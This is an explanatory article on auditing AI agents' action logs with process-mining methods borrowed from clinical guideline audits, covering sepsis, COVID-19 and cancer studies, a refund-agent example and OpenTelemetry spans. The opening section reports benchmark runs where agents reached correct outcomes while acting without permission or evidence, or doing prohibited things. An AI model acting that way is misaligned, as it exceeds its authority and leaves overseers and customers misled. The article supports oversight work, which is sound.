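# Auditing the action sequences of AI agents with process mining methods from clinical care

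## Event logs, care pathways and agent runs

Process mining techniques use time-stamped records to reconstruct how people or machines did a piece of work and compare that with how it should be done. Companies apply them to purchasing and invoicing. Hospital researchers apply them to patient treatment, where medical guidelines provide a standard for comparison. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task by choosing and taking a series of actions. It also leaves time-stamped records, so an auditor can try the same techniques on them.

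Most tests of agents check the result, but an agent can reach the right result by a wrong or forbidden route. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) measured how often this happens in patient advocacy, the work of helping a patient to obtain care that a clinician has already recommended. The study built 47 simulated cases from real ones and gave each case to 14 language models three times. Software checked every action as the agent took it, for instance whether the patient had consented before the agent sent records to a clinic. The agent reached every required outcome in 921 of the 1,974 runs (a run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the request to the end), but it broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those 921, or 28%. It lacked a necessary permission in 164 of these 254 runs, acted or wrote without the necessary evidence in 126, and did something expressly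 prohibited in 88; some runs failed in more than one way. Claude Opus 5 reached all the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs and Grok 4.6 in 66.0%, but the share of runs that also passed every procedural check was 52.5% for both.

Other studies also found violations in runs scored as successful, though their figures are hard to compare. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined runs on a benchmark of simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, and found that between 27% and 78% of the reported successes concealed a violation. A language model made most of those judgments, whereas the patient-advocacy study used fixed rules. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a higher figure for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with at least one violation in 48 of 58 runs that had a perfect score. But some of the rules in that study were minor. One frequent breach was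 to write to the customer and make a tool call (a request to outside software, such as a database query or a payment function) in the same message, which need not affect the outcome. Such percentages depend heavily on how many rules the investigators wrote and how much each one matters.

A flawed sequence of actions can matter even before it causes harm. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes two runs of an agent that answers questions about program code. In one, the agent searched the code, read the relevant file and answered. In the other, it gave the same correct answer from memory without looking anything up, a method that will fail without warning as soon as the code changes. Elkoussy and Perez also count it as a failure when a medical triage agent skips a required check for contraindications, even if its recommendation turns out to be right.

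To see the difference, an auditor needs the trajectory, which is the ordered record of a run's messages, tool calls and results. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies of such records in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*. They note that trajectories include intermediate decisions and tool interactions that the final output often leaves out, but warn that even a detailed log may not be sufficient evidence. One reason, according to Cao and colleagues, is that an ordinary trajectory lists the agent's tool calls and their parameters but contains no judgement of whether the agent told the customer the truth about the results.

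### Events, cases, traces and variants

The basic input of process mining is the event log, a table in which each row is one event. According to *Process Mining*, an overview by van der Aalst, one of the field's founders, most tools require every event to have a case, an activity and a time. The case groups events that belong together, such as those from one hospital stay or one agent run. The activity names the kind of step the event records. Columns for the person responsible, the cost or the place are optional.

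The hospital rows below come from a sample log in *Process mining for healthcare* (Munoz-Gama, Martin and colleagues, 2022). The patients in the log have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agent rows are invented and show an agent handling a refund request.

| Hospital case | Activity | Time | Agent case | Activity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 253 | Emergency triage | 11:33:50 | Run 17 | Verify customer | 09:14:03 |
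| Patient 259 | Lactic acid test | 11:38:55 | Run 17 | Look up order | 09:14:05 |
| Patient 253 | Admission to normal care | 11:55:26 | Run 17 | Check policy | 09:14:09 |
| Patient 259 | Admission to intensive care | 11:58:30 | Run 17 | Issue refund | 09:14:16 |
| Patient 253 | Intravenous liquid | 12:05:33 | Run 17 | Notify customer | 09:14:18 |

Two patients' events alternate in the hospital half, as they would in any busy ward, and the case column is what allows an analyst to pull them apart. Taking the rows of patient 253 in order of time gives triage, admission to normal care, intravenous liquid. That ordered list of activities is the patient's trace, at least as far as this fragment goes. The clock times have done their work once the order is fixed, and many techniques then discard them. (Engineers who monitor software also speak of traces, by which they mean the raw technical record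 of a request. Those are telemetry traces here, and an analyst still has to turn them into an event log.)

Cases with identical traces belong to the same variant. Van der Aalst illustrates this with an imaginary log of 800 pizzas. The cook must add tomato, cheese and salami between making the base and baking, but can add them in any order, and the log contains one variant for each of the six possible orders. The most common variant accounts for 400 pizzas and the two rarest for 25 each. Real logs tend to be similarly uneven. A fifth of the variants may cover four fifths of the cases, with the rest spread over a long tail of rare variants. Van der Aalst notes that this tail often contains most of the compliance problems. An auditor who looks only at typical behaviour will therefore tend to miss those problems.

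The two halves of the table are less alike than they look. Hospitals can take the names in the activity column from clinical codes that many institutions share and maintain. Nobody maintains equivalent codes for agent actions, so somebody had to decide that a particular function call counts as "check policy".

### Three tasks

Process mining research began in the late 1990s, and its literature commonly divides the work into three tasks.

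Process discovery uses only the traces in an event log, without a description of how the work should go, to build a diagram or formal model of the paths that the cases took. For the pizzas, a good discovery algorithm would produce a model in which the three toppings may come in any order but baking follows all of them.

Conformance checking compares a log with a process model to find where they disagree. The meaning of a disagreement depends on where the model came from. People write a normative model to specify how the work should go, so a departure from it may be undesired behaviour. An algorithm discovers a descriptive model from past cases, so a departure from it shows only that a case was unusual. The two are easy to confuse with agents, because a company may have thousands of recorded runs and no written procedure. If its agent has always skipped a check, conformance checking against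 a model learned from those runs will not flag the omission.

The third task, enhancement, uses the log to improve an existing model. Analysts may add the typical waiting time between two steps, or repair the model where practice has shown it to be wrong. Enhancement matters less to an auditor than the other two tasks, but some departures from the written procedure will turn out to be sensible, and then the procedure needs repair.

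### Guidelines and pathways

An auditor could compare a hospital's log with a clinical guideline or a care pathway. *Extracting and transforming clinical guidelines into pathway models* repeats a definition of clinical guidelines as systematically developed statements that help practitioners and patients decide on appropriate care in specific circumstances. A care pathway, or clinical pathway, organises the care of a well-defined group of patients over a well-defined period. Hospitals usually derive their pathways from guidelines and fit them to local conditions. According to *Guide to clinical practice guidelines*, the main difference is that pathways are more explicit about the sequence and timing of treatment. For example, a guideline might recommend prompt antibiotics for suspected sepsis, while an emergency department's pathway would set out who takes the blood samples, who gives the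 drug, and in what order.

The term "clinical pathway" dates from 1985 and has been defined in many ways. *Clinical pathway modelling* cites a survey that found 84 different definitions for the years 2000 to 2003 alone. *What is a clinical pathway?* later proposed four criteria, including that the plan should translate guidelines or evidence into local structures and that it should detail the steps of care. "Pathway" can also refer to either planned or actual care. In *Clinical and operational insights from data-driven care pathway mapping*, Manktelow, Iftikhar and colleagues (2022) distinguish the formal pathway, which is how care should go, from the "de facto" pathways that patients actually followed. The formal pathway corresponds to what an auditor of agents would call the intended workflow, a model or set of rules for how the task should go. Process discovery is used to find the de facto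 pathways.

The distinction between guidelines and pathways applies fairly directly to software. A shop's refund policy, which sets out who qualifies for a refund, resembles a guideline, while the steps an agent should take to handle a request resemble a pathway. Checking the order of an agent's actions requires a pathway, so a company that has written only a policy has to write out the steps before it can audit those actions.

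### Why compare agents with hospitals

Clinical care may be a better comparison for AI agents than factories or invoicing departments, where much of process mining began. In those settings, as Manktelow and colleagues observe, both the surroundings and the sequence of operations are highly structured. In clinical care, only part of the order is fixed. Anaesthesia must precede surgery, for example, but routine nursing observations follow their own schedule. Patients with the same diagnosis also have other illnesses, respond differently to the same drug, and may refuse it. *A Comparative Process Mining Analysis of Road Trauma Patient Pathways* found a complicated set of variants even in a fairly simple process, the transport of road accident victims to hospital. It concludes that analysts should not discard infrequent variants without first asking what caused them.

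Physicians also have the authority to depart from protocol, which Munoz-Gama and colleagues compare to breaking the glass on a fire alarm. When a patient develops an unexpected complication or a surge of admissions overwhelms the ward, staff do something the written procedure does not cover. Other departures exist mainly in the data. Nurses who should enter a patient's vital signs at once may jot them on a notepad and type them in later in the shift, perhaps because there are too few computers. The log then makes the measurements look late, although only the data entry was delayed.

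The work of agents varies in similar ways. Requests differ, the agent chooses its own steps, and several routes may be acceptable. A method that treated every departure from a single path as an error would be useless in a hospital, and probably for agents too. Healthcare offers auditors experience with this kind of variation, but not a finished solution. Munoz-Gama and colleagues found no evidence that hospitals had taken up process mining systematically, beyond targeted case studies by researchers.

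Agent runs pose a new difficulty because an agent may take different steps in response to the same request, whereas a patient's condition can often explain an unusual course of treatment. In *COMPASS*, Dorsch, Henselmann and Harth repeatedly asked the same question of an agent that writes database queries. They chose model settings to minimise randomness, but the agent still produced queries that differed in meaning.

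### Who proposed mining agent runs

This kind of unexplained variation led researchers to process mining. In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David (2025) of IBM Research proposed treating agent trajectories as event logs to help developers separate intended from unintended variation. They tried the method on a simple calculator agent. Dorsch and colleagues at Fraunhofer IIS, a German research institute, published their own method the same year. They treated each trajectory as a case and each action, thought or observation as an event, and used the resulting models to improve the agent's instructions and to check rules such as "no query before a search".

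*Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026) points out that an older line of research, agent system mining, had already organised event logs around agents but did not provide for features of language-model agents such as recorded reasoning or the cost of generating text. Vu, Körner and colleagues, most of them at the software company SAP, designed an event format for such agents that existing process mining tools can read, and tried it on 371 runs of a simulated coffee shop staffed by four agents.

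Several other groups took up the idea in 2026 for different purposes. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) models runs as event logs to improve agents' performance. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) treats each conversation as a case and uses the mined workflow for testing. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) describes its analysis as process mining applied to agents, but its purpose is control, and it intervenes during the run. Elkoussy and Perez also aimed at control, adapting conformance checking to tool calls. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts compact workflow models from runs, chiefly to predict next steps and failures, and mentions safety auditing as a further use. The technical idea is now fairly common, but its use by an auditor judging somebody else's deployed agent is much less developed.

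*From Event Logs to Governed Action* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agentic process mining" for a different project, in which agents use an organisation's mined logs to decide what to do next. These agents are users of process mining, and their own runs are not studied.

### The refund agent

Suppose an online shop lets an agent handle refund requests. The shop expects the agent to verify the customer (V), look up the order (L) and check the refund policy (P). The agent should then issue the refund (R) or decline it (D), and in both cases notify the customer (N). Run 17 in the table above followed this route, and its trace is VLPRN. The shop's log holds 100 runs. Each run is one case, and the cases fall into five variants.

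| Variant | Runs | What the agent did, in order |
|---|---|---|
| VLPRN | 60 | Verified the customer, looked up the order, checked the policy, refunded, notified |
| VLPDN | 20 | Verified the customer, looked up the order, checked the policy, declined, notified |
| VLRN | 10 | Verified the customer, looked up the order, refunded, notified |
| LVPRN | 6 | Looked up the order, verified the customer, checked the policy, refunded, notified |
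| VLPRRN | 4 | Verified the customer, looked up the order, checked the policy, refunded twice, notified |

The letters give only the activities and their order. They leave out the sums of money, the text of the messages, and whether each call to the payment function succeeded.

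## How hospitals check recorded care against guidelines

The refund log records what the agent did in each run, but not which of the five variants are acceptable. Hospital auditors can judge recorded treatment against clinical guidelines. A study at the university hospital in Aachen, Germany, carried out the whole procedure, from turning a guideline into a model to explaining why treatment departed from it.

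### The Aachen audit

Benevento, Pegoraro and colleagues (2022), in *Process Modeling and Conformance Checking in Healthcare*, examined how one hospital treated COVID-19 patients, many of them in intensive care, between January 2020 and June 2021. They checked this care against guidance from STAKOB, a German working group of treatment centres for highly infectious diseases. Software cannot compare prose with a log, so the team redrew the guidance as a flowchart with 23 activities and about 36 branching points. In the flowchart, a patient receives drugs, then oxygen if needed, and moves to intensive care if the condition worsens. The options there include mechanical ventilation, proning (turning the patient face down) and ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The team discussed the flowchart with three of the hospital's physicians over three meetings and revised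 it until all the physicians approved.

The hospital's information system supplied 269 cases. The team removed incomplete cases and stays of more than 70 days, which the doctors thought might reflect late registration. It also merged minor activities and filtered out infrequent variants. The remaining 187 cases still followed 135 different variants. Compliance problems tend to occur in rare variants, so the team may have discarded some serious departures before counting began.

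Software then matched each patient's trace to the closest path through the flowchart, a technique called alignment, and counted the steps that matched and those that did not. It also calculated fitness, a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the recorded behaviour the model allows. Fitness was 0.69 for the 106 patients of the first wave of infections, 0.66 for the 59 of the second and 0.69 for the 22 of the third. These scores are almost equal, although treatment changed a good deal between the waves. The counts for single activities are more informative. Some of those for the first wave were:

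| Activity | Matched | Recorded but not expected at that point | Expected but not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of antibiotics | 58 | 2 | 0 |
| Start of high-flow oxygen | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| Admission to intensive care | 20 | 35 | 0 |
| Start of ventilation | 9 | 33 | 2 |
| Start of ECMO | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Discharge from intensive care | 6 | 48 | 14 |

The hospital gave antibiotics almost entirely as the guideline specifies. High-flow oxygen was due 20 times under the guideline but appeared in the log once. The hospital used ECMO ten times, but never at the point shown in the flowchart.

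Benevento and colleagues interpreted most of the departures as reasonable responses to circumstances. Physicians may have judged high-flow oxygen unsuitable for a patient's condition. They may have admitted someone to intensive care early because of an unforeseen crisis, or late because the ward was full. Staff might end proning early if the patient developed pressure sores. Dexamethasone first appeared in the log in the second wave, and 23 of its 38 recorded starts did not match the model. The hospital was also giving it to patients outside intensive care, contrary to the guidance.

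These explanations are plausible but untested. The study left interviews with physicians about the departures for future work, although some of its authors worked in the hospital's intensive care department. The log does not record waiting for a bed, so nobody can tell from it whether the cause was a full ward or a clinical decision.

Some of the departures probably never happened. The log gave the date of each event but not the hour, so the order of events within a day was unreliable. If a patient came off the ventilator in the morning and left intensive care that afternoon, but the log listed the discharge first, the alignment would show the patient leaving intensive care while still on a ventilator. Benevento and colleagues found discharges that seemed to precede the end of ventilation. They acknowledged the problem with the dates and suggested weighting the results by the probability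 of each possible order, but did not estimate how many departures were due to the missing times.

A Spanish study of the same disease used a much looser standard and got a very different result. In *Improving Hospital Process Management through Process Mining*, Ardimento, Bernardi and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,479 patients of one hospital group. They wrote a set of rules rather than a detailed flowchart. For instance, triage must come before discharge from the emergency department, and staff must monitor a patient at least once before discharge from the ward. Every trace satisfied these core rules. The remaining deviations were missing emergency visits and inconsistent timestamps, which were most common in emergency stays of less than four hours. But almost any patient who spends days on a ward will have a temperature or blood pressure reading, so perfect compliance with the monitoring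 rule is weak evidence of good care. The results may differ from Aachen's more because one standard was stricter than because one hospital gave better care.

### Time limits in sepsis care

Guidelines for sepsis set deadlines, which an auditor can check only if the log has reliable clock times. Bakhshi, Hassannayebi and Sadeghi (2023), in *Optimizing Sepsis Care through Heuristics Methods in Process Mining*, checked two of these deadlines for 1,050 patients of a Dutch hospital. Patients should receive antibiotics within one hour and have their lactic acid measured within three hours. Lactic acid can indicate that tissues are short of oxygen. The data came from *Sepsis Cases* (2016), a public log covering November 2013 to June 2015. The hospital missed the antibiotic deadline in almost 58% of cases and the lactic acid deadline in about 1.2%.

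The same records fitted a model of the order of care at 97.8%. That model was built partly from the log itself, which favours a high score, but the more important reason for the discrepancy is that it contained no deadlines. A patient who received the right treatments in the right order but several hours late would still fit the model perfectly.

Bakhshi and colleagues thought the one-hour rule might be too strict, since not every patient in the log had clear symptoms of sepsis. They also distrusted some of the times, which nurses and doctors had entered by hand. Some antibiotics were recorded as given 24 hours after triage, and others before staff had filled in the triage form. The true share of late treatments is therefore uncertain.

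A larger American study found even lower compliance, and medical experts found a flaw in the measurement. *How Compliant is Sepsis Treatment?* (Tripathi, Roy and colleagues, 2026) checked 2,438 sepsis episodes against eight rules from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international guideline. Antibiotics given within 60 minutes scored 1, and the score fell gradually after that. At *t* minutes it was exp(−(*t* − 60)² / (2 × 30²)), which gives 0.61 at 90 minutes and 0.14 at 120. The average score was 0.24, and only 13% of episodes met the 60-minute deadline.

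The experts pointed out that doctors usually suspect sepsis before a patient reaches intensive care and often give antibiotics at that stage. The study measured time from the sepsis onset recorded in the database, and many patients had received antibiotics before then. The scoring penalised this early treatment, although the guideline was meant to encourage it. An episode with no recorded antibiotics scored zero, whether staff had failed to give the drug or only failed to record it.

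High scores in this study also need careful interpretation. Scores for the rule on restoring blood pressure averaged 0.97, but the rule applied only to patients who had received an earlier intervention. Tripathi and colleagues attribute the high average to survivorship bias, because patients had to survive to that stage to be counted.

The share of patients treated within an hour was 13% in the American data and about 42% in the Dutch. It was 58% in a group of French and Spanish emergency departments, according to EMJ's *Delays in Sepsis Antibiotics Double Mortality Risk*. These figures can't be used to rank the hospitals because the patients differed, and the Dutch study measured the delay from triage while the American one measured it from recorded onset. An auditor who gives the refund agent a deadline for notifying customers will also have to choose whether the clock starts at the customer's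 message, the agent's first action or the refund.

### Departures that the hospital had chosen

*A process mining approach for clinical guidelines compliance* (Savino, Chiloiro and colleagues, 2023) reports that 413 of 453 rectal cancer patients at a hospital in Rome between 2017 and 2021 received treatment outside the European guideline. The guideline sorts patients into four risk groups and recommends particular combinations of radiotherapy, chemotherapy and surgery for each. Treatment departed from it for 76% of patients in the early group, 82% in the intermediate, 92% in the locally advanced and 98% in the advanced.

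The main reasons were differences between the guideline and the hospital's own protocols. For long-course radiotherapy, the guideline sets a total dose of 45 to 54 gray, the unit of absorbed radiation, while the protocols allowed up to 55. The protocols also allowed doctors to add a drug, oxaliplatin, to the chemotherapy of high-risk patients. The department had adopted these changes deliberately, and the authors knew about them because they worked there. An outsider with the same log could have found the higher doses but could not have known that they were hospital policy.

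The check gave only a yes or no for each patient, so a radiation dose one gray too high counted the same as a missing operation. Savino and colleagues proposed adding "soft" constraints that would treat small departures as small. Their result also depended on having the dose in the log. Radiotherapy, chemotherapy and surgery had often taken place in the expected order, and a trace with only activity names would have looked normal. The refund log has the same weakness because it omits the amounts of money.

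Other departures arise from a shortage of equipment. *Checking Medical Process Conformance by Exploiting LLMs* (2025) found that four hospitals in northern Italy complied with a rule on the timing of stroke diagnosis and two rules on clot-dissolving treatment. The problems it found with other rules involved the availability of MRI scanners, so reminding doctors of the guideline would not have solved them.

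A whole service can also work differently from its design. Yardley, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Exploration of National Health Service Talking Therapies Care Pathways*, studied two sites of England's public programme for anxiety and depression. The programme uses "stepped care", in which patients with milder conditions start with a low-intensity treatment, such as guided self-help, and move up to a more intensive one if they need it. Only 3.32% of patients at one site and 4.19% at the other took both steps. These percentages don't measure compliance, because patients who recover after guided self-help have no reason to move up, the guidance allows people with severe conditions to start at the higher level, and the figures include everyone referred, many of whom never completed treatment. Deciding which patients had taken the wrong route would require a judgement about each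 patient's needs.

### High scores and missing care

Patients who have had a melanoma removed should return for check-ups for ten years. In *Process Mining and Conformance Checking of Long Running Processes* (2018), Rinner, Helm and colleagues compared that schedule with the records of 1,023 patients in Vienna. Every check-up had the same name in the log, so the software could not have distinguished a missed visit from a late one. The team therefore renamed each visit after the period it fell in, such as the first quarter of the first year.

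Mean fitness was 98.4%, yet 665 of the patients had dropped out of the hospital's programme, some perhaps to attend another clinic. The most common trace, shared by 148 patients who came for one check-up and did not return, scored 98.8%. It scored so high because the only penalty set for dropping out was for a single missing event at the end of the trace. The score therefore measured how regularly patients came while they were still in the programme. That is a sensible thing to measure, but a hospital manager who saw only the 98.4% would probably think that hardly anybody had missed their check-ups.

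*Monitoring Colorectal Cancer Screening at Scale* (Monteiro, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in the bowel cancer screening programme of northern Portugal, which sends people a stool test and refers those with a positive result for colonoscopy. The study compared 2022–2023 with 2024–2025, using a log of 1.18 million invited people. Fitness was close to 1.00 in both periods against models that an algorithm had derived from the logs, because those models permitted nearly everything that had occurred. But only about 60% of the people with a positive test who entered follow-up in primary care reached colonoscopy within a year, while European guidelines recommend more than 90%.

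Precision was more useful for detecting change. It falls as a model allows more behaviour that was never recorded. The model of the earlier period had a precision of 0.53 on its own log and 0.45 on the later one, so people in the later period were using a narrower part of what the model allowed. Some of the drop may have occurred only because the later group was observed for less time, which left less time for repeat invitations to appear.

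The definition of a breach can also hide missing care. In *LLM-Orchestrated Conformance Checking in Stroke Care Without Computer-Interpretable Guidelines*, Leonardi, Montani and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn 463 discharge letters from a hospital in Alessandria, Italy, into traces. They used other language models to extract rules from the Italian stroke guideline and convert them into executable code. More than 86% of the traces conformed to the final set of 50 rules. Each rule could be met, broken or not applicable. A rule was broken if the hospital carried out a procedure incorrectly, for example too late, and not applicable if, among other reasons, the patient had not had the procedure. A hospital could therefore wrongly omit a treatment without being recorded as breaking a rule. Under the same definition, the refund agent would not break a rule about how to check the policy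 in the ten VLRN runs, because it skipped the check and the rule would not apply.

### Do departures go with worse outcomes?

Most of these audits did not test whether patients fared worse when their care departed from the guideline. Savino and colleagues and Monteiro and colleagues both left that question to later work. The studies that did look at outcomes show that the question is difficult to answer from a log.

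The Vienna study found opposite relationships between compliance and survival depending on which patients it included. Rinner and colleagues first divided the 246 patients with more than two years of follow-up into three equal groups by fitness score. The probability of surviving five years was about 5% higher in the most compliant group than in the least compliant. An older study of thin melanomas, which they cite, had also found a better prognosis among patients who came at least once a year. But when they added patients with shorter follow-up, making 358 in all, the relationship reversed. A patient whose cancer had already reached stage IV might attend one check-up and die before missing any, and so score very high, while patients who lived for years had many more chances to miss an appointment.

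In the American sepsis data, patients in the high-compliance group spent 3.8 days in intensive care, against 5.1 in the low-compliance group. But across 2,362 episodes, the correlation between compliance and length of stay was only −0.026, which accounts for less than a tenth of one percent of the variation. This is too weak to support Tripathi and colleagues' conclusion that failures in the first hour are the primary driver of prolonged critical care. Length of stay is also an ambiguous outcome because patients who die early have short stays, and the study did not examine mortality.

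Evidence linking late antibiotics to worse outcomes comes mainly from clinical research that did not use process mining. The analysis reported in EMJ covered 872 adults with suspected sepsis in 23 emergency departments and found that delayed antibiotics were associated with twice the risk of death. It was a post hoc analysis of patients who had not been randomly assigned to early or late treatment, so other differences between the two groups could explain part of the result. Still, a link between one specific delay and death is easier to interpret than a link between an overall compliance score and survival.

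Harry and Samara (2026), in *Conformance-Aware Predictive Process Monitoring for Early Detection of Sepsis Deterioration*, asked whether departures from the reference model could give early warning. They used the public Dutch log, cut off each patient's trace after three, five or ten events, and tried to predict a later move to intensive care or a severe discharge outcome. They scored each prediction model by the probability that it ranks a patient who will deteriorate above one who will not, where guessing scores 0.5. Adding features of the care process, including alignment costs, raised their best model's score from 0.689 to 0.744. The most influential feature was how fast a patient's trace was moving away from the reference model.

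That result does not show that departures harm patients. Harry and Samara's reference model came from the log, not from a guideline, so a departure meant only that the patient's care was unusual. Doctors have good reason to treat a deteriorating patient in unusual ways. The Spanish COVID-19 study has the same problem. Patients whose vital signs were checked more than six times a day died more often than those checked four or five times, which Ardimento and colleagues attributed to sicker patients needing closer monitoring. Manktelow and colleagues list one study, by Li and colleagues, that estimated how much a variation in practice changed the odds of an outcome, but such estimates seem to be uncommon.

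On this evidence, a departure from a guideline is a reason to examine a case, but a low compliance score is a poor measure of harm. An auditor of AI agents is likely to face the same confounding. For example, difficult refund requests will tend to produce both more unusual runs and more complaints, even if the unusual steps were correct.

### What the audits needed

Each comparison started from an existing guideline that experts broadly accepted, but the guideline still needed considerable work. In Alessandria, a language model extracted 161 rules from the stroke guideline, and physicians had it correct those that were wrong or incomplete. Many rules were then dropped because they concerned prevention or needed data that the hospital did not routinely collect. According to the review *Data-Driven Guideline Adherence in Data Representation and Compliance Measurement*, the most common approach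 is to translate each recommendation into a rule with an event, a condition and a required action. Some of the studies it covers also weight the rules by clinical importance.

The audits also needed records that named events consistently. The Aachen log had 33 activity labels before cleaning. The American sepsis records contained 1,691 different drug descriptions, including brand names, generic names and abbreviations, which Tripathi and colleagues had to sort into categories such as antibiotics. Their two automatic methods agreed on 94% of the drug descriptions but only 61% of the 650 microbiology test descriptions. In Alessandria, medical experts approved a list of standard activity names before the language model wrote the traces. *Adherence to Guidelines Supported by Process Mining* (2025) recommends taking such names from SNOMED CT, a standard clinical terminology.

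Finally, the checks needed people who could explain why care had departed from the guideline, or only seemed to have. Physicians recognised the early antibiotics in the American data and the local radiotherapy protocol in Rome. In the study of talking therapies, knowledge of the records, more than of medicine, came partly from staff of Mayden, which supplies the clinics' record software. They had helped set up the pathway stages at each site and knew which oddities in the data were common to all sites.

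## Extracting an event log from agent runs

Hospital systems file their records by patient, so the clinical audits started with events that were already grouped by patient. An agent's records are mostly by-products of software monitoring, and the auditor has to organize them into cases and activities. How to do that depends on the audit question. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the refund agent ever paid a refund without first checking the policy.

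### Choosing the case

The refund log treats each run as a case, which works for checking verification only if the agent handles each request in a single run. A customer may pass verification in the morning and return to the same chat in the afternoon to ask for the money, and the software may start a new run. The afternoon trace then has no verification event (V), so the auditor would report a missing check that the agent had in fact made. Treating the whole user session as the case prevents this error.

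An auditor who wants to know whether the shop ever refunded an order twice needs to treat each customer order as a case, because even a session is too small. Two runs a week apart could each refund the same order, and each would have the trace VLPRN, which looks normal on its own.

In *Evaluating the Bias in Hospital Data*, Uhl, Augusto and colleagues (2024) studied how bed shortages affected patients' routes through a French hospital group. They recorded separate identifiers for the patient and the stay, and built one trace per stay. An auditor of agents can likewise keep the run, session and order number in separate columns and group the same events differently for each question.

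The Aachen team removed unfinished cases, which is reasonable when a patient is still in hospital. But an agent's run may be unfinished because the software crashed just after paying the customer, so the auditor should keep such runs and mark them as incomplete.

### Spans and telemetry traces

Many of the raw records will follow the formats of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises monitoring data. Its basic unit for following a request is the span, a record of one timed operation. A span has a name, a start, an end and, unless it is the first, a reference to the parent span that it belongs under. The spans of one request share an identifier and together form a telemetry trace, which has the shape of a tree. This invented extract comes from one of the four VLPRRN runs, in which the refund agent called the payment function twice:

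| Span | Parent | Operation | Start | End | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | invoke_agent refund_agent | 10:02:11 | 10:03:03 | |
| 8 | 1 | chat | 10:02:24 | 10:02:27 | |
| 9 | 1 | execute_tool create_refund | 10:02:27 | 10:02:57 | timeout |
| 10 | 1 | chat | 10:02:57 | 10:02:59 | |
| 11 | 1 | execute_tool create_refund | 10:02:59 | 10:03:00 | |
| 12 | 1 | chat | 10:03:00 | 10:03:02 | |
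| 13 | 1 | execute_tool send_email | 10:03:02 | 10:03:03 | |

The operation names come from OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI. *Beyond Black-Box Benchmarking* (Moshkovich, Mulian and colleagues, 2025) reported that these dealt largely with calls to language models and gave little support for agents. They have grown since, and the *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists eight operations, including "chat" for a call to a model, "execute_tool" for running a tool and "invoke_agent" for starting an agent. A span that records the start of an agent must name the operation and the model's provider. It must also give the agent's name, its version and a conversation identifier if the software has them, and an error type if the operation failed.

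By default, software that follows the OpenTelemetry conventions does not record the agent's instructions and messages, because they are likely to contain personal data. If somebody turns this recording on, the software may still shorten them. In OpenTelemetry's example, the arguments and result of a tool call appear inside those messages. A company that kept the default settings may therefore have a record that its agent called the payment function, but not of the order or the amount.

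Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the software company TrueFoundry, that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. They still had "Development" status and no official release by 21 August. The current text also covers planning, workflows, an agent's memory and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools.

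The database company Greptime (2026) lists the changes to OpenTelemetry's naming rules by release. Version 1.37 replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", and version 1.41 began requiring a tool span's name to include the tool's name. OpenTelemetry asks the developers of older software not to switch to the new names by default, so one company's records can contain both. A filter written for the new names will drop runs recorded under the old names without warning.

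Even a complete set of spans leaves out much of what an auditor wants to know. Spans exist only where the agent's software produces them, and they do not expose the model's private reasoning. They also do not give the business meaning of a call, so somebody has to map "create_refund" to "issue refund". Wang writes that two teams can produce valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a model call means.

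### From spans to events

Of the seven rows in the extract, the auditor needs only the two calls to the payment function and the email. The "chat" rows record calls to the language model. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, such a call either generates a response or requests a tool call. A requested refund may never be issued, because the surrounding software may block the request or ask a person to approve it. The event "issue refund" should therefore come from the tool's own span or, better, from the payment provider's records. Keeping the span's number in the event log lets a reader find the original span.

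The policy check is harder to extract. If the agent fetches the policy with a tool, the call leaves a span. But if the shop pasted the policy into the agent's instructions, the agent can apply it during an ordinary model call without leaving a separate record. The ten VLRN runs have no P, but this shows that the agent skipped the check only if every check produces an event, which the auditor must establish first. The shop could fix this for future runs by making the agent submit each request to a separate eligibility function, which would record the call.

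### Clocks, retries and parallel calls

Each machine timestamps its spans with its own clock, and two clocks can differ by more than the time between two steps. In run 17, the agent checked the policy at 09:14:09 and issued the refund at 09:14:16. If the refund's timestamp came from a payment server whose clock was eight seconds slow, the log would put the refund at 09:14:08, before the check. Taking all timestamps from the machine that runs the agent avoids this. The parent references can also be used to check the order, since an operation cannot begin before the one that called it.

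Events with the same timestamp cause a milder form of the problem that Aachen had with dates. A sample log in *A Framework for Object-Centric Predictive Monitoring of Collaborative Processes* (Calegari, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) shows a laboratory receiving a blood sample and analysing it in the same second, 07:17:25. The laboratory must have received the sample first, but sorting by timestamp can't establish that order. The auditor should treat such events as simultaneous unless other evidence settles their order.

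An operation that takes time can be ordered by when it starts or when it ends. Suppose the agent asks a supervisor for approval at 10:00, pays the customer at 10:04 and receives the approval at 10:10. Sorting by start time puts the approval before the payment, even though the agent paid before receiving it. To test whether a check preceded an action, the auditor should require end(check) ≤ start(action), a condition that fails here. Process mining logs can preserve both times by recording the start and completion of an activity as separate events, as Uhl and colleagues do for hospital stays.

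The failed call in the extract shows why errors belong in the log. The agent's software stopped waiting for the payment function after 30 seconds. The payment may have failed, or it may have gone through and only the confirmation got lost, in which case the second call paid the customer again. An auditor who deletes failed calls as noise turns VLPRRN into VLPRN and misses a possible double payment. Keeping both calls but dropping the error column will probably lead the auditor to accuse the agent of paying twice. The log should include both calls, their results and the payment reference, if there is one.

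Parallel calls create meaningless differences between traces. If the agent looks up the order and checks the policy at the same time, either call may finish first, depending on server speed, and identical runs can fall into two variants. One remedy is to compare runs as graphs, as Moshkovich and colleagues did with a calculator agent that can work on several parts of a formula at once. They still found large differences between repeated runs on the same problem, so parallel calls do not explain all the variation.

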